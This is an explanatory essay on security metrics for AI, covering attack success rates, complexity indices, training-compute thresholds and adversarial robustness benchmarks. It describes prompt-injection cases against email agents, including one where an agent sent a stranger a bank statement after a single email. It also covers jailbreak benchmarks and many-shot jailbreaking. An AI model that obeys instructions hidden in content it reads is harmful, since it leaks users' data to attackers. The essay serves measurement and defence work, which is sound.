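# Security Metrics for AI: Their Use by Developers, Operators and Regulators, and the Difficulty of Setting Thresholds

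## What a security metric is, and three uses proposed for it

A security metric is a quantity, measured in a stated way, that represents how well a system withstands deliberate attack. Companies already use such metrics for their ordinary computer networks, such as the average time they take to patch a known flaw or the share of staff who respond to a fake phishing email. The metrics proposed for AI are newer, and people agree on them less. One proposal is to use them in designing AI systems, monitoring systems already running, and setting rules for which systems may go on the market.

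A company might use an AI agent to read its email. The agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with access to a mailbox and a few tools. It summarises new messages, answers questions about old ones, and can send replies or open files without approval. Anyone who knows the address can send it text, which makes it possible to attempt prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions into a message and the model follows them as if its user had given them. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the mail as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them.

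Attackers already try this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each message had a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could lead an AI assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

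Two trials from February 2026 gave opposite results on how secure such an agent is. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, posted an agent's address on a forum popular with programmers and invited readers to extract a secret file. Some 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders arrived in three days, and none worked. By June there had been 6,000 attempts, still without a success, according to Willison (2026). In Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a journalist sent an agent one email from an unknown address, asking for bank details, and about a minute later received a (fake) bank statement as an attachment.

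Both agents ran on the same software, OpenClaw. But Irarrázaval used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, with fifteen lines of security rules, while the journalist used a version of Qwen3 small enough for an ageing home computer and told it only to summarise unread mail. Each result therefore applies to one model with one set of instructions, facing whoever happened to attack it, and not to OpenClaw or email agents in general.

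Developers, operators and regulators would want different facts. The developer, who designs and tests the agent, has to choose a model and write its instructions, and wants to know which combination of the two leaks less and whether the better one is good enough to release. The operator, who runs the agent day to day (here, the company's IT department), wants to know whether something is going wrong now. The regulator, who never sees the mailbox, has to decide whether every agent of this kind on the market meets some minimum standard, using a test that produces the same result whoever runs it.

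### Metrics, proxies and thresholds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to measuring ordinary information security, *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024). It defines a measure as any objective number that results from measurement, and a metric as something that helps people track progress or make decisions with respect to a set target. Under this definition, an assessor's "level 3" rating of a company is not a measure, because the 3 is a label for a set of qualities and means nothing outside that assessment. A proper record of a measure includes its formula, its scope, the source of the data, how often someone collects it, and who is responsible.

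A metric for the email agent could be "the percentage of the 500 hostile emails in our test set after which the agent sends a file to an outside address, counted by the test team on every new version." This meets the standard, whereas "highly resistant to prompt injection" does not. The percentage is an attack success rate, the most common security metric for language models.

It is also a proxy, a quantity that people measure because they cannot measure the one they care about. The company cares whether the next determined attacker will get in and how much damage will follow, which nobody can observe in advance. Testers therefore count successes on a fixed collection of attacks, or measure how large and intricate the system is, or how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. They hope the result rises and falls with the actual risk, but sometimes it does not. In *Towards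 Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) describe medical algorithms that predict what a patient's care will cost and use the prediction as a proxy for how ill the patient is. Minority groups with poorer access to care spend less on it, so an accurate prediction of cost can still understate their illness. That proxy fails without anyone trying to break it, but in security, Shen and colleagues warn, an adversary may deliberately game any given set of monitoring metrics.

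A threshold is the value of a metric at which a decision changes. The NIST guide calls it a target, which can be a range or a single upper or lower bound. Measurement alone cannot set a threshold. A team can measure that an agent fails on 2% of a test set, and another team can check that result. Whoever then decides that no agent should be released with a failure rate above 1% is making a choice, which depends on how much harm they will accept and what it would take to lower the rate.

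### Release gate, alarm level, legal minimum

Developer, operator and regulator each need a threshold of their own, and the three have little in common beyond the name.

| | Release gate | Alarm level | Legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Developer | Operator | Regulator, often through a standards body |
| When someone checks it | Before each release | Continuously, while the system runs | Before sale, after a substantial change, and on inspection |
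| What follows a crossing | The release waits while engineers rework the system | A person investigates, and may cut off the agent's tools | The product stays off the market, or the authorities order its withdrawal |

A release gate can be as complex as the developer likes, since the developer knows the product. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security methods for agents, recommends hard caps on catastrophic events and on violations of firm rules, with the developer free to optimise usefulness, speed and cost within those caps. Other metrics are diagnostic, meaning that engineers use them to find faults but not to decide whether to release the product. A developer following this advice might hold back the email agent if it leaked a single password in testing, but tolerate some exposure of harmless context.

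An alarm level depends mostly on how many false alarms the staff can tolerate. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. The organizers tuned each classifier guarding the assistant to flag fewer than 5% of harmless messages. At a company that receives 2,000 harmless emails a day, a detector that flagged 5% of them would raise 100 false alarms daily. If that proves too many, the operator can change the level the following week.

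A legal minimum changes slowly and binds everyone, including firms that had no say in it. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, use the refrigerator as their example of a mature case. US law limits how much energy a refrigerator of a given capacity may use in a year, and the limit is accompanied by test procedures, labelling rules and a revision process that took decades to build. When they wrote, the rules for AI contained nothing similar. New York City, for instance, required an independent bias audit of hiring software but set no pass mark.

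"Operator" here means whoever runs the deployed system. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines the word more broadly to include providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Under the Act, the company with the email agent would be a deployer, and the term "provider" is close to "developer" as used here.

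A legal minimum can appear in a technical standard instead of a law. A technical standard is a document in which a standards body sets out such things as test methods and required levels of performance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as something "with which compliance is not compulsory", but the EU links some standards, called harmonised standards, to its laws. The European Commission asks a European standards organisation to draft one, assesses the draft against its request, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, the authorities then presume that a high-risk system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

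A number in a voluntary document can work much like a legal minimum, because following it is the safest way to show compliance. Late standards can also delay legal duties. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late.

### A proposal to serve all three with the same numbers

*Quantifying AI Vulnerabilities* (Kereopa-Yorke, April 2024) proposed three metrics for the security of AI systems. The System Complexity Index measures how much information it takes to specify a system. The Lyapunov Exponent for AI Stability, which comes from chaos theory, measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. Nash Equilibrium Robustness, which comes from game theory, measures how far an adversary must depart from a stable pattern of play before the system's behaviour breaks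 down.

Developers could use these metrics to compare architectures and find weak points early. Operators could track all three metrics continuously and respond to threats in real time. Regulators could set "quantitative thresholds and benchmarks for acceptable levels of complexity, stability, and robustness".

The paper is a proposal that defines the metrics, explains the theories behind them, and compares them qualitatively with existing techniques. It reports no measurements on real systems and suggests no threshold values. Kereopa-Yorke concedes that the metrics may not always match actual risks and calls for empirical studies.

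The paper proposes a combined security score with a flaw that a trial on even two real systems would probably have exposed. The score is a weighted sum of the three metrics, with no negative weights. But high complexity and high instability are supposed to be bad signs, while high strategic robustness is a good one. The score therefore rises both when a system gets worse and when it gets better, so no threshold on it could separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Reversing the sign of strategic robustness would fix this.

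Still, the broad claim deserves a hearing apart from these particular formulas, because a better metric might succeed where they fail. It rests on four premises:

1. Some quantity tracks security.
2. People can measure that quantity reliably.
3. The same quantity serves developers, operators and regulators.
4. There is a cut-off that someone can defend.

Piorkowski and colleagues call a security metric valid if it actually measures security. They add that it should be monotonic, so that a real improvement in the system produces a better score. There is already reason to doubt the validity of some benchmark scores for the email agent. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest against models that attackers had beaten less than 5% of the time on older benchmarks. Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, failed on 32% of the replayed attacks, and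 GPT-4o failed on 58%. The older benchmarks each contained between 100 and 1,000 attacks built from templates, and a low attack success rate on them was evidently a poor guide to what inventive people could do.

A metric's reliability is easy to misjudge, because many discrepancies between published figures reflect differences between tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% when the attack came directly through chat and 3.77% when it was in material an agent was processing, such as emails or web pages. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for an attacker with one attempt and 2.0% for an attacker with fifteen. These four numbers can all be right because they come from different tests, so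 the definition of a metric should state how it is measured.

A metric is less reliable if the same test gives different results on the same system, but with agents it is not always clear whether the system has stayed the same. After a few hundred attacks, Irarrázaval's agent began skipping emails that looked like injection attempts. Around the five-hundredth, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An agent that has become this suspicious is probably harder to fool than a newly started one, so the 4,000 emails were not repeated trials of the same system.

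It is less clear that one metric can serve developers, operators and regulators. A developer can compute an attack success rate because the developer launched the attacks and knows how many there were. An operator doesn't know how many incoming messages are hostile and can't count the attacks that succeed unnoticed. The complexity of an agent's model stays the same unless someone alters the model, so an operator who tracked it would see no change during an attack. Regulators need a metric that applies across different types of model, which Piorkowski and colleagues also list among the desirable properties. Operators also can't monitor every metric. Shen and colleagues consider it relatively easy to monitor a given metric against a threshold, but each additional metric raises the risk of false alarms and missed deviations.

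Whoever sets a cut-off has to be able to explain why it is 2% and not 1% or 5%. This is harder for AI agents than for refrigerators, because a kilowatt-hour is the same in every kitchen and no one is trying to make the refrigerator fail. A failure rate that is perhaps acceptable in an agent that only writes summaries would be reckless in one that can change a supplier's payment details. The survey of agent safety therefore calls for thresholds specific to the scenario and to how much the agent may do on its own. Such thresholds suit a developer with one product better than a regulator who has to cover thousands. Willison's criterion doesn't depend on a failure rate. Even after 6,000 failed attacks, he would not recommend deploying a production system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

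## Complexity as a measure of security

Complexity is an obvious candidate for a single measure of security, if one exists. A defender has to find every weakness in a system, while an attacker needs only one, so anything that makes the system harder to check helps the attacker. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of components. An email agent with five tools has ten pairs that might combine badly, such as a tool that reads private files and one that sends messages. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs. Kereopa-Yorke argues that more complex systems are harder to analyse, test and verify, and may be more prone to vulnerabilities and unintended behaviour.

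Few engineers would dispute that complexity makes ordinary software harder to secure, but they could measure complexity in several ways. They could count the bits needed to describe a system, the branches in its code, its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or the computation used to train it. An engineering change can lower one of these counts without changing the others.

### The System Complexity Index

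Kereopa-Yorke counts bits of description. The System Complexity Index of an AI system A is

SCI(A) = K(A) / log(n)

with n standing for the number of different inputs that the system could receive. K(A) is the system's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A file of a million zeros has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Kereopa-Yorke divides by log(n) so that people can compare systems with inputs of different sizes, and treats a higher index as a sign that a system is harder to secure.

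The same paper describes the index as the amount of information an attacker would need to know or manipulate to compromise the system, which would mean that systems with a high index are harder to attack. But attackers rarely need a description of the whole system. For example, the journalist who got a bank statement out of an email agent needed only one message.

More fundamentally, no program can compute K for every file. Running all possible programs, from shortest to longest, until one outputs the file can fail because some programs never stop and no general method can identify them all. The search could therefore run forever on a short program that might still output the file. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives the proof that no other method can work either. Suppose some program could compute K. Then, for any m, a short search program could use it to find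 and print the first file with a complexity of at least m bits. But the search program and m together describe that file, and writing down m takes only about log m bits. For m equal to one billion, that is 30 bits plus the fixed length of the search program. So a file with no description shorter than a billion bits would have a very short one, which is a contradiction.

Estimates can approach K from above. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it together form a program that produces the original, so K cannot be larger than their combined length. Longer searches can lower the estimate, but as Vitányi explains, nobody can tell in general when it has reached K, and no computable method approaches K from below. Kereopa-Yorke accepts these limits and proposes estimating the index from the size of the system after Lempel-Ziv compression, a standard method based on finding repeated sequences.

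The gap between the estimate and K can be very large. Vitányi thinks a good compressor comes fairly close on natural data, provided the data contain nothing like the digits of π, which look patternless although a short program generates them. The parameters of an untrained neural network are similar, because they are usually pseudorandom numbers that a few lines of code can regenerate exactly from one starting value. The network's Kolmogorov complexity may be a few kilobytes, while its compressed file would still take up gigabytes.

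An upper bound on K would have some use to a regulator who wanted to cap complexity. If the compressed file were under the cap, the true K would be too (allowing for the small unpacking program), so the test could err only by failing a system whose true K was under the cap. But the result would depend on the compressor. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the statistical information in the weights of language models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found only about 11 to 12 bits of information per weight in files that used 16.

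Most of the difference comes from the exponent, the part of each stored number that gives its rough magnitude. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that the exponent takes up 8 bits but carries about 2.6 bits of information, and that only about 40 of its 256 possible values ever occur. Some compressors remove this kind of redundancy better than Lempel-Ziv methods do. Tan and colleagues report that LZ4, a pure Lempel-Ziv compressor, reaches about 80% of the theoretical limit, while the best alternatives reach over 99%. Changing compressors could therefore lower a model's index by about a fifth, so any standard based on the index would have to specify which compressor to use.

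### Testing the index on a 7-billion-parameter model

Kereopa-Yorke's verbal definition of the index covers a system's architecture, parameters and training data. For a language model, the training data would dominate the index because they run to terabytes of text. Few developers publish their training data, so an outside tester would have to work from the model file.

A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 14 GB, or 112 billion bits. Suppose it has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a context window, the longest text it can take in at once, of 32,768 tokens. The number of possible full-length inputs is 131,072 to the power of 32,768. The base-2 logarithm of this number is 17 × 32,768, or about 557,000. Without compression, the index is 112 billion divided by 557,000, or about 201,000.

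| Version of the model | File size | log₂(n) | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, 32,768-token window | 14 GB | 557,000 | 201,000 |
| The same model, compressed without loss to 70% | 9.8 GB | 557,000 | 141,000 |
| 4-bit weights, 32,768-token window | 3.5 GB | 557,000 | 50,000 |
| 16-bit weights, 65,536-token window | 14 GB | 1,114,000 | 101,000 |
| 4-bit weights, 65,536-token window | 3.5 GB | 1,114,000 | 25,000 |

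Lossless compression lowers the estimate by 30% but leaves every output the same, so it cannot have changed the model's security. A defender of the index could reply that K did not change either, and that the smaller file only gives a better estimate of K.

That reply doesn't work for the 4-bit version. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to let a model run on cheaper hardware, permanently discards information, so the drop in the index is mostly real. The drop would remain if both files were compressed. Based on figures from Tan and colleagues, a common 4-bit format would shrink to about 3 GB and the 16-bit file to about 10 GB. If the index tracked security, the 4-bit model should be much easier to secure.

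*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested several versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on 300 requests for dangerous, illegal or inappropriate help. Another model judged whether each reply complied. The 16-bit version complied with 14.67% of the requests, compared with 11.00% for a version compressed with AWQ, a 4-bit method, and 19.00% for one compressed with INT4, a simpler 4-bit method. With 300 requests, neither 4-bit result differs from the 16-bit one by much more than chance could produce. The eight-point gap between the two 4-bit versions, which take up about the same space, is less likely to be due to chance. In a separate test of how willing the model was to go along with deceptive requests, the rate rose from 42.67% at 16 bits to 53.67% with INT4.

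Earlier research had also given mixed results. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarizes it as showing that quantization usually weakens safety but can also make a model more likely to refuse, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness. The method of quantization evidently matters, and file size doesn't show which method was used.

A comparison between models of different sizes also counts against the index. Agnihotri and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller related model, complied with 56.67% of harmful requests at 16 bits, almost four times the rate of the larger model, though on a somewhat larger sample of the same benchmark. With INT4 its rate rose to 77.56%, but 42% of its replies were then too repetitive to count as coherent. The model had both the smallest file in the experiment and the worst result. However, some of the apparent compliance was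 probably gibberish that would not help an attacker, and refusing harmful requests is only one part of security.

The formula also handles the context window badly. Doubling the window doubles log(n), so the index halves if the weights stay about the same, even though a longer window gives an attacker more room. The attacker can bury instructions in a longer document, or fill the prompt with invented examples of a model answering harmful questions, a technique that Anthropic researchers described in 2024 as many-shot jailbreaking. (A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse.) Some adjustment for input size may be reasonable when comparing an image classifier with a chatbot, but dividing by log(n) gives a developer a better score for accepting more untrusted text. A developer could cut the index by seven-eighths by quantizing the model to 4 bits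 and doubling its window, without doing any security work.

### Cyclomatic complexity

In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity, a measure programmers still use, which counts the independent routes through a piece of code. The calculation uses a graph in which each block of instructions is a point and each possible jump between blocks is an arrow. For a single function with E arrows and N points, the complexity is E − N + 2. In most code this equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. A function that checks whether a sender is known, whether an attachment is of a permitted type and whether it is too large makes three decisions and scores 4. Four tests are enough to take every branch at least once.

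McCabe suggested an upper limit of 10 for the cyclomatic complexity of each function, which he called reasonable but not magical, and many programming teams still use it. When a function exceeds the limit, someone usually splits it into smaller functions or explains why it has to stay as it is.

The evidence that complexity predicts vulnerabilities is modest. Longer functions tend to contain more branches, and Martin Shepperd argued in 1988 that for much software cyclomatic complexity is no more than a proxy for the number of lines of code, which is often a better predictor. He was writing about faults and development effort in general. Yonghee Shin and Laurie Williams studied security specifically, testing nine complexity measures on Mozilla's JavaScript engine in 2008, and the strongest correlation they found with security problems was 0.30.

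In 2011 Shin, Williams and two colleagues had more success with the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel. They combined complexity measures with records of how often each file had changed and who had worked on it. Their models flagged over 80% of the files with known vulnerabilities, with a false positive rate below 25%. A team could use such a model to decide which files to inspect first. But the result comes from the combined measures, so it doesn't show that cyclomatic complexity is a better guide to vulnerabilities than a count of lines.

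Cyclomatic complexity is also less useful for language models than for the ordinary software around them, such as the code that opens attachments and checks permissions. The program that runs a model is fairly short and repeats much the same matrix multiplications for every input, while the behaviour that matters depends on the weights. A model trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply can run on identical code and so have identical cyclomatic complexity.

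The System Complexity Index has the opposite weakness. Suppose the company gives its email agent a tool for making bank transfers. The code might take up 10 KB, which would raise the index of a 14 GB system by less than one part in a million, even though few changes could matter more to an attacker.

### The universal law of robustness

There is a mathematical reason to think that more complexity can make the learned part of an AI system more secure. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it. The paper measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in the input that caused it. If the constant is low, an attacker who can alter an input only slightly can't change the output much.

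The theorem concerns n training examples, each consisting of d numbers and a label between −1 and 1. Its main assumptions are these:

- The labels contain some noise, with variance σ², that nobody could predict from the inputs.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
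- The model belongs to a family with p parameters, whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in n and d. A small change in the parameters changes the model's outputs only a little.

Then, with high probability, every model in the family whose mean squared training error is below σ² by a margin ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

(ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. With as many parameters as examples, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √d. To keep it from growing with d, the model needs about nd parameters. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Taken at face value, a model with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of order 28 or more, and bringing it down to order 1 would take about 47 million parameters.

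Fitting n data points generally takes only n parameters, because n equations can generally be solved with n unknowns, but the resulting function can swing wildly between the points. A smooth fit requires more parameters. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random and a fixed function has Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, a smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs, so it can't be close to +1 on half of them and close to −1 on the other half. The probability that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). In a family of N such functions, the probability that at least one matches is at most N times as large, which remains tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². For a family with p parameters, the number N of meaningfully different functions is such that log N is about p, up to logarithmic factors, so p must be at least about nd/L².

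Roughly nd parameters are also enough. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth fit that places a gentle bump at each of the n training examples. It stores each example's d coordinates and label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers.

Because the proof counts functions, it also applies to Kolmogorov complexity. Fewer than 2^(k+1) functions have descriptions of k bits or less. If k is far below nd/L², probably none of them fits the noisy data with a Lipschitz constant as low as L. Bubeck and Sellke don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their theorem for finite families. A smooth fit therefore has a minimum description length, and a regulator who capped K could exclude every smooth model for a task while admitting brittle ones. Bubeck and Sellke also show that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, improves the trade-off between size and smoothness by at most a logarithmic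 factor in the size of the large model.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other data distributions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Three-layer networks still need the limit, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed some with enormous weights that violate the law.

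The original theorem also fits classifiers poorly. A classifier picks the category with the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by ten changes the Lipschitz constant but none of the decisions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead measures stability by the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the decision changes. It proves that a classifier with about as many parameters as training examples must be unstable if it fits noisy data, and that high stability again requires about nd parameters. The result covers quantized networks. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, stability rose as networks grew wider.

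The law's accuracy in real cases is less certain. Bubeck and Sellke compared it with earlier MNIST experiments, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 pixels would allow, so they assumed an effective dimension of between 15 and 150. The law then gave an estimate of 1 million to 10 million parameters, which is in the right range if one accepts the assumption. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gave 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke called the whole exercise highly speculative.

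The law also gives only a necessary condition, so a model can have far more than nd parameters and still be easy to fool. It covers only models that fit their training data more closely than the noise should allow, so it may not apply if a developer stops training early. Whether language models fit their data this closely is debatable. Von Berg and colleagues think the models have enough capacity to do so, but a 7-billion-parameter model often trains on trillions of tokens and cannot memorise them all. Smoothness of this kind is also weak evidence of resistance to prompt injection, because a hostile email is not a slightly altered version of a harmless one.

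The engineers' case for simplicity can still hold, because it mainly concerns the parts of a system that people have to inspect. A company can use a large model for its email agent and still give the agent few tools and permissions. A single complexity score for the whole agent would combine the size of the model, which may need to be large, with the number of tools and permissions, which should be small.

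### Training-compute thresholds

The nearest legal equivalent to a complexity limit is a threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute measures the work of building a model, not the length of its description, so quantizing the finished model does not change it. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^23 operations.

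The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models above 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

Neither law bans a model that exceeds its threshold. In Europe the developer must notify the Commission and may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer takes on additional duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents. In California the developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

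The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and an outsider can check the figure against hardware and records. High thresholds also spare small companies, which can't afford training runs that large. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds of any kind, with an average of 1.56. Support was milder for using compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny, at 0.68. Respondents from the private sector leaned slightly against it, at −0.17, while the rest averaged 0.79.

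The experts agreed more firmly, at 1.20, that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. In a public consultation that accompanied the survey, 25 of the 45 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 warned that compute thresholds quickly go out of date. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. A developer can also plan a training run to finish just under the threshold.

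Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that compute thresholds miss some of the most dangerous systems. The Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. They also cite a dataset of Chinese origin for training models to find radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. Such systems need far fewer than 10^26 operations. This is a strong objection to using compute as the boundary of military risk, but a weaker one to using it to decide which general-purpose models deserve a closer look.

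Compute is an indirect proxy for security in the narrower sense of withstanding attack, because it stands in for capability, which correlates only weakly with resistance to jailbreaks. An email agent built on a small, easily fooled model would fall below both thresholds. The laws use compute to decide whom to question, but answering those questions requires other measurements.

Gupta and Reddie also object that compute thresholds are easy to renegotiate, because nobody has defined the harm they are meant to prevent. The United States has already dropped some. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That same month, the Commerce Department issued export rules that used training compute to decide which model weights to restrict. Within four months it announced it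 would withdraw them, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. The European and Californian laws provide for revision instead. The Commission can change the EU figure without a new act of Parliament, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

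## Robustness to small changes in the input

Complexity and training compute describe what went into a model, but testers can also measure how the finished model behaves by changing an input slightly and seeing whether the answer changes. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In the classic case, an attacker adjusts the colours in a photograph of a cat too faintly for a person to notice, and the model labels it a truck. Researchers have studied such images since 2013, and they define robustness more exactly than most other AI security researchers do.

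### Distances and robust accuracy

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Computers usually store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. They commonly use two distances between an original image and an altered one:

- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
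- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number.

Turning one pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each, which gives an L2 distance of 1.73 and an L-infinity distance of 1. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives almost the same L2 distance, 1.74, but an L-infinity distance of 0.03. A person would probably spot the white dot but could easily miss the other change. An L-infinity limit therefore permits faint changes everywhere, while an L2 limit also lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few places.

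Robust accuracy at a given distance is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly however an attacker alters them within that distance. Testers cannot try every alteration, so they run several strong attacks and measure the share of images that the model classifies correctly under all of them. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, this share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

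The main public ranking is RobustBench, which runs a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10, whose photographs belong to ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. These are some of the entries as of April 2026:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the strongest known attack |
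|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, 2024 (ranked first) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The 2024 model plus MeanSparse, an added filtering step | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Small network with a provable guarantee, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |

Adversarial training means attacking each training image and teaching the model the right answer for the altered version. The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports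 a slightly better result, 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, for a model outside the ranking. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the top RobustBench entry reaches only 42.66%.

Even the best models fail on about a quarter of these tiny photographs. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They estimated that real photographs of one class vary in about 10 independent directions, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072. Most of those images look like noise to a person, but they fill so much of the space that any photograph of a dog is close to an image the network labels a cat. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the confidently assigned images varied in fewer directions.

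### A pass mark on robust accuracy

A regulator could require, say, 70% robust accuracy at 8/255. This rule would be much better defined than a cap on complexity, and a few existing models would pass. But the measured figure can fall without any change to the model when testers use a stronger attack, so a model that passes by half a point could fail the following year. MeanSparse lost two points when testers attacked it with a method suited to its filter, and dropped from first place to second. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, relies on the AutoAttack column and still calls MeanSparse the most robust model. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that temporarily lets the alteration exceed the limit and then shrinks it back. On 105 robust models, it succeeded more often than AutoAttack with a fraction of the computation.

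Robustness also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5% right, and found them 12 percentage points less accurate on average. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the gap was 7.6 points. The top robust model gets 6.3% of unaltered images wrong, about twelve times the error rate of the best ordinary one. A company whose system faces few attackers may reasonably decide that robustness isn't worth the lost accuracy, so a single pass mark for robustness across all products would be hard to defend.

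Robust accuracy also seems to have a ceiling well below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that it would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. They then showed people the 2,629 altered images their best model got wrong. Assuming people would get all the other images right, human accuracy was also about 90%.

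Some of the altered images no longer showed the original object. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid, and in 39% of those the model and most of the human viewers agreed on the same wrong class. If a picture of a horse now looks like a deer, "deer" is arguably the right answer. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. A standard that demanded 95% on this benchmark would probably require models to give some answers that people would call wrong, though the exact ceiling is uncertain because the human viewers were only three members of the research team.

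The limit of 8/255 is therefore too loose for some images and too tight to cover many real attacks. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by far more than 8 steps, and a driver would still read the sign correctly.

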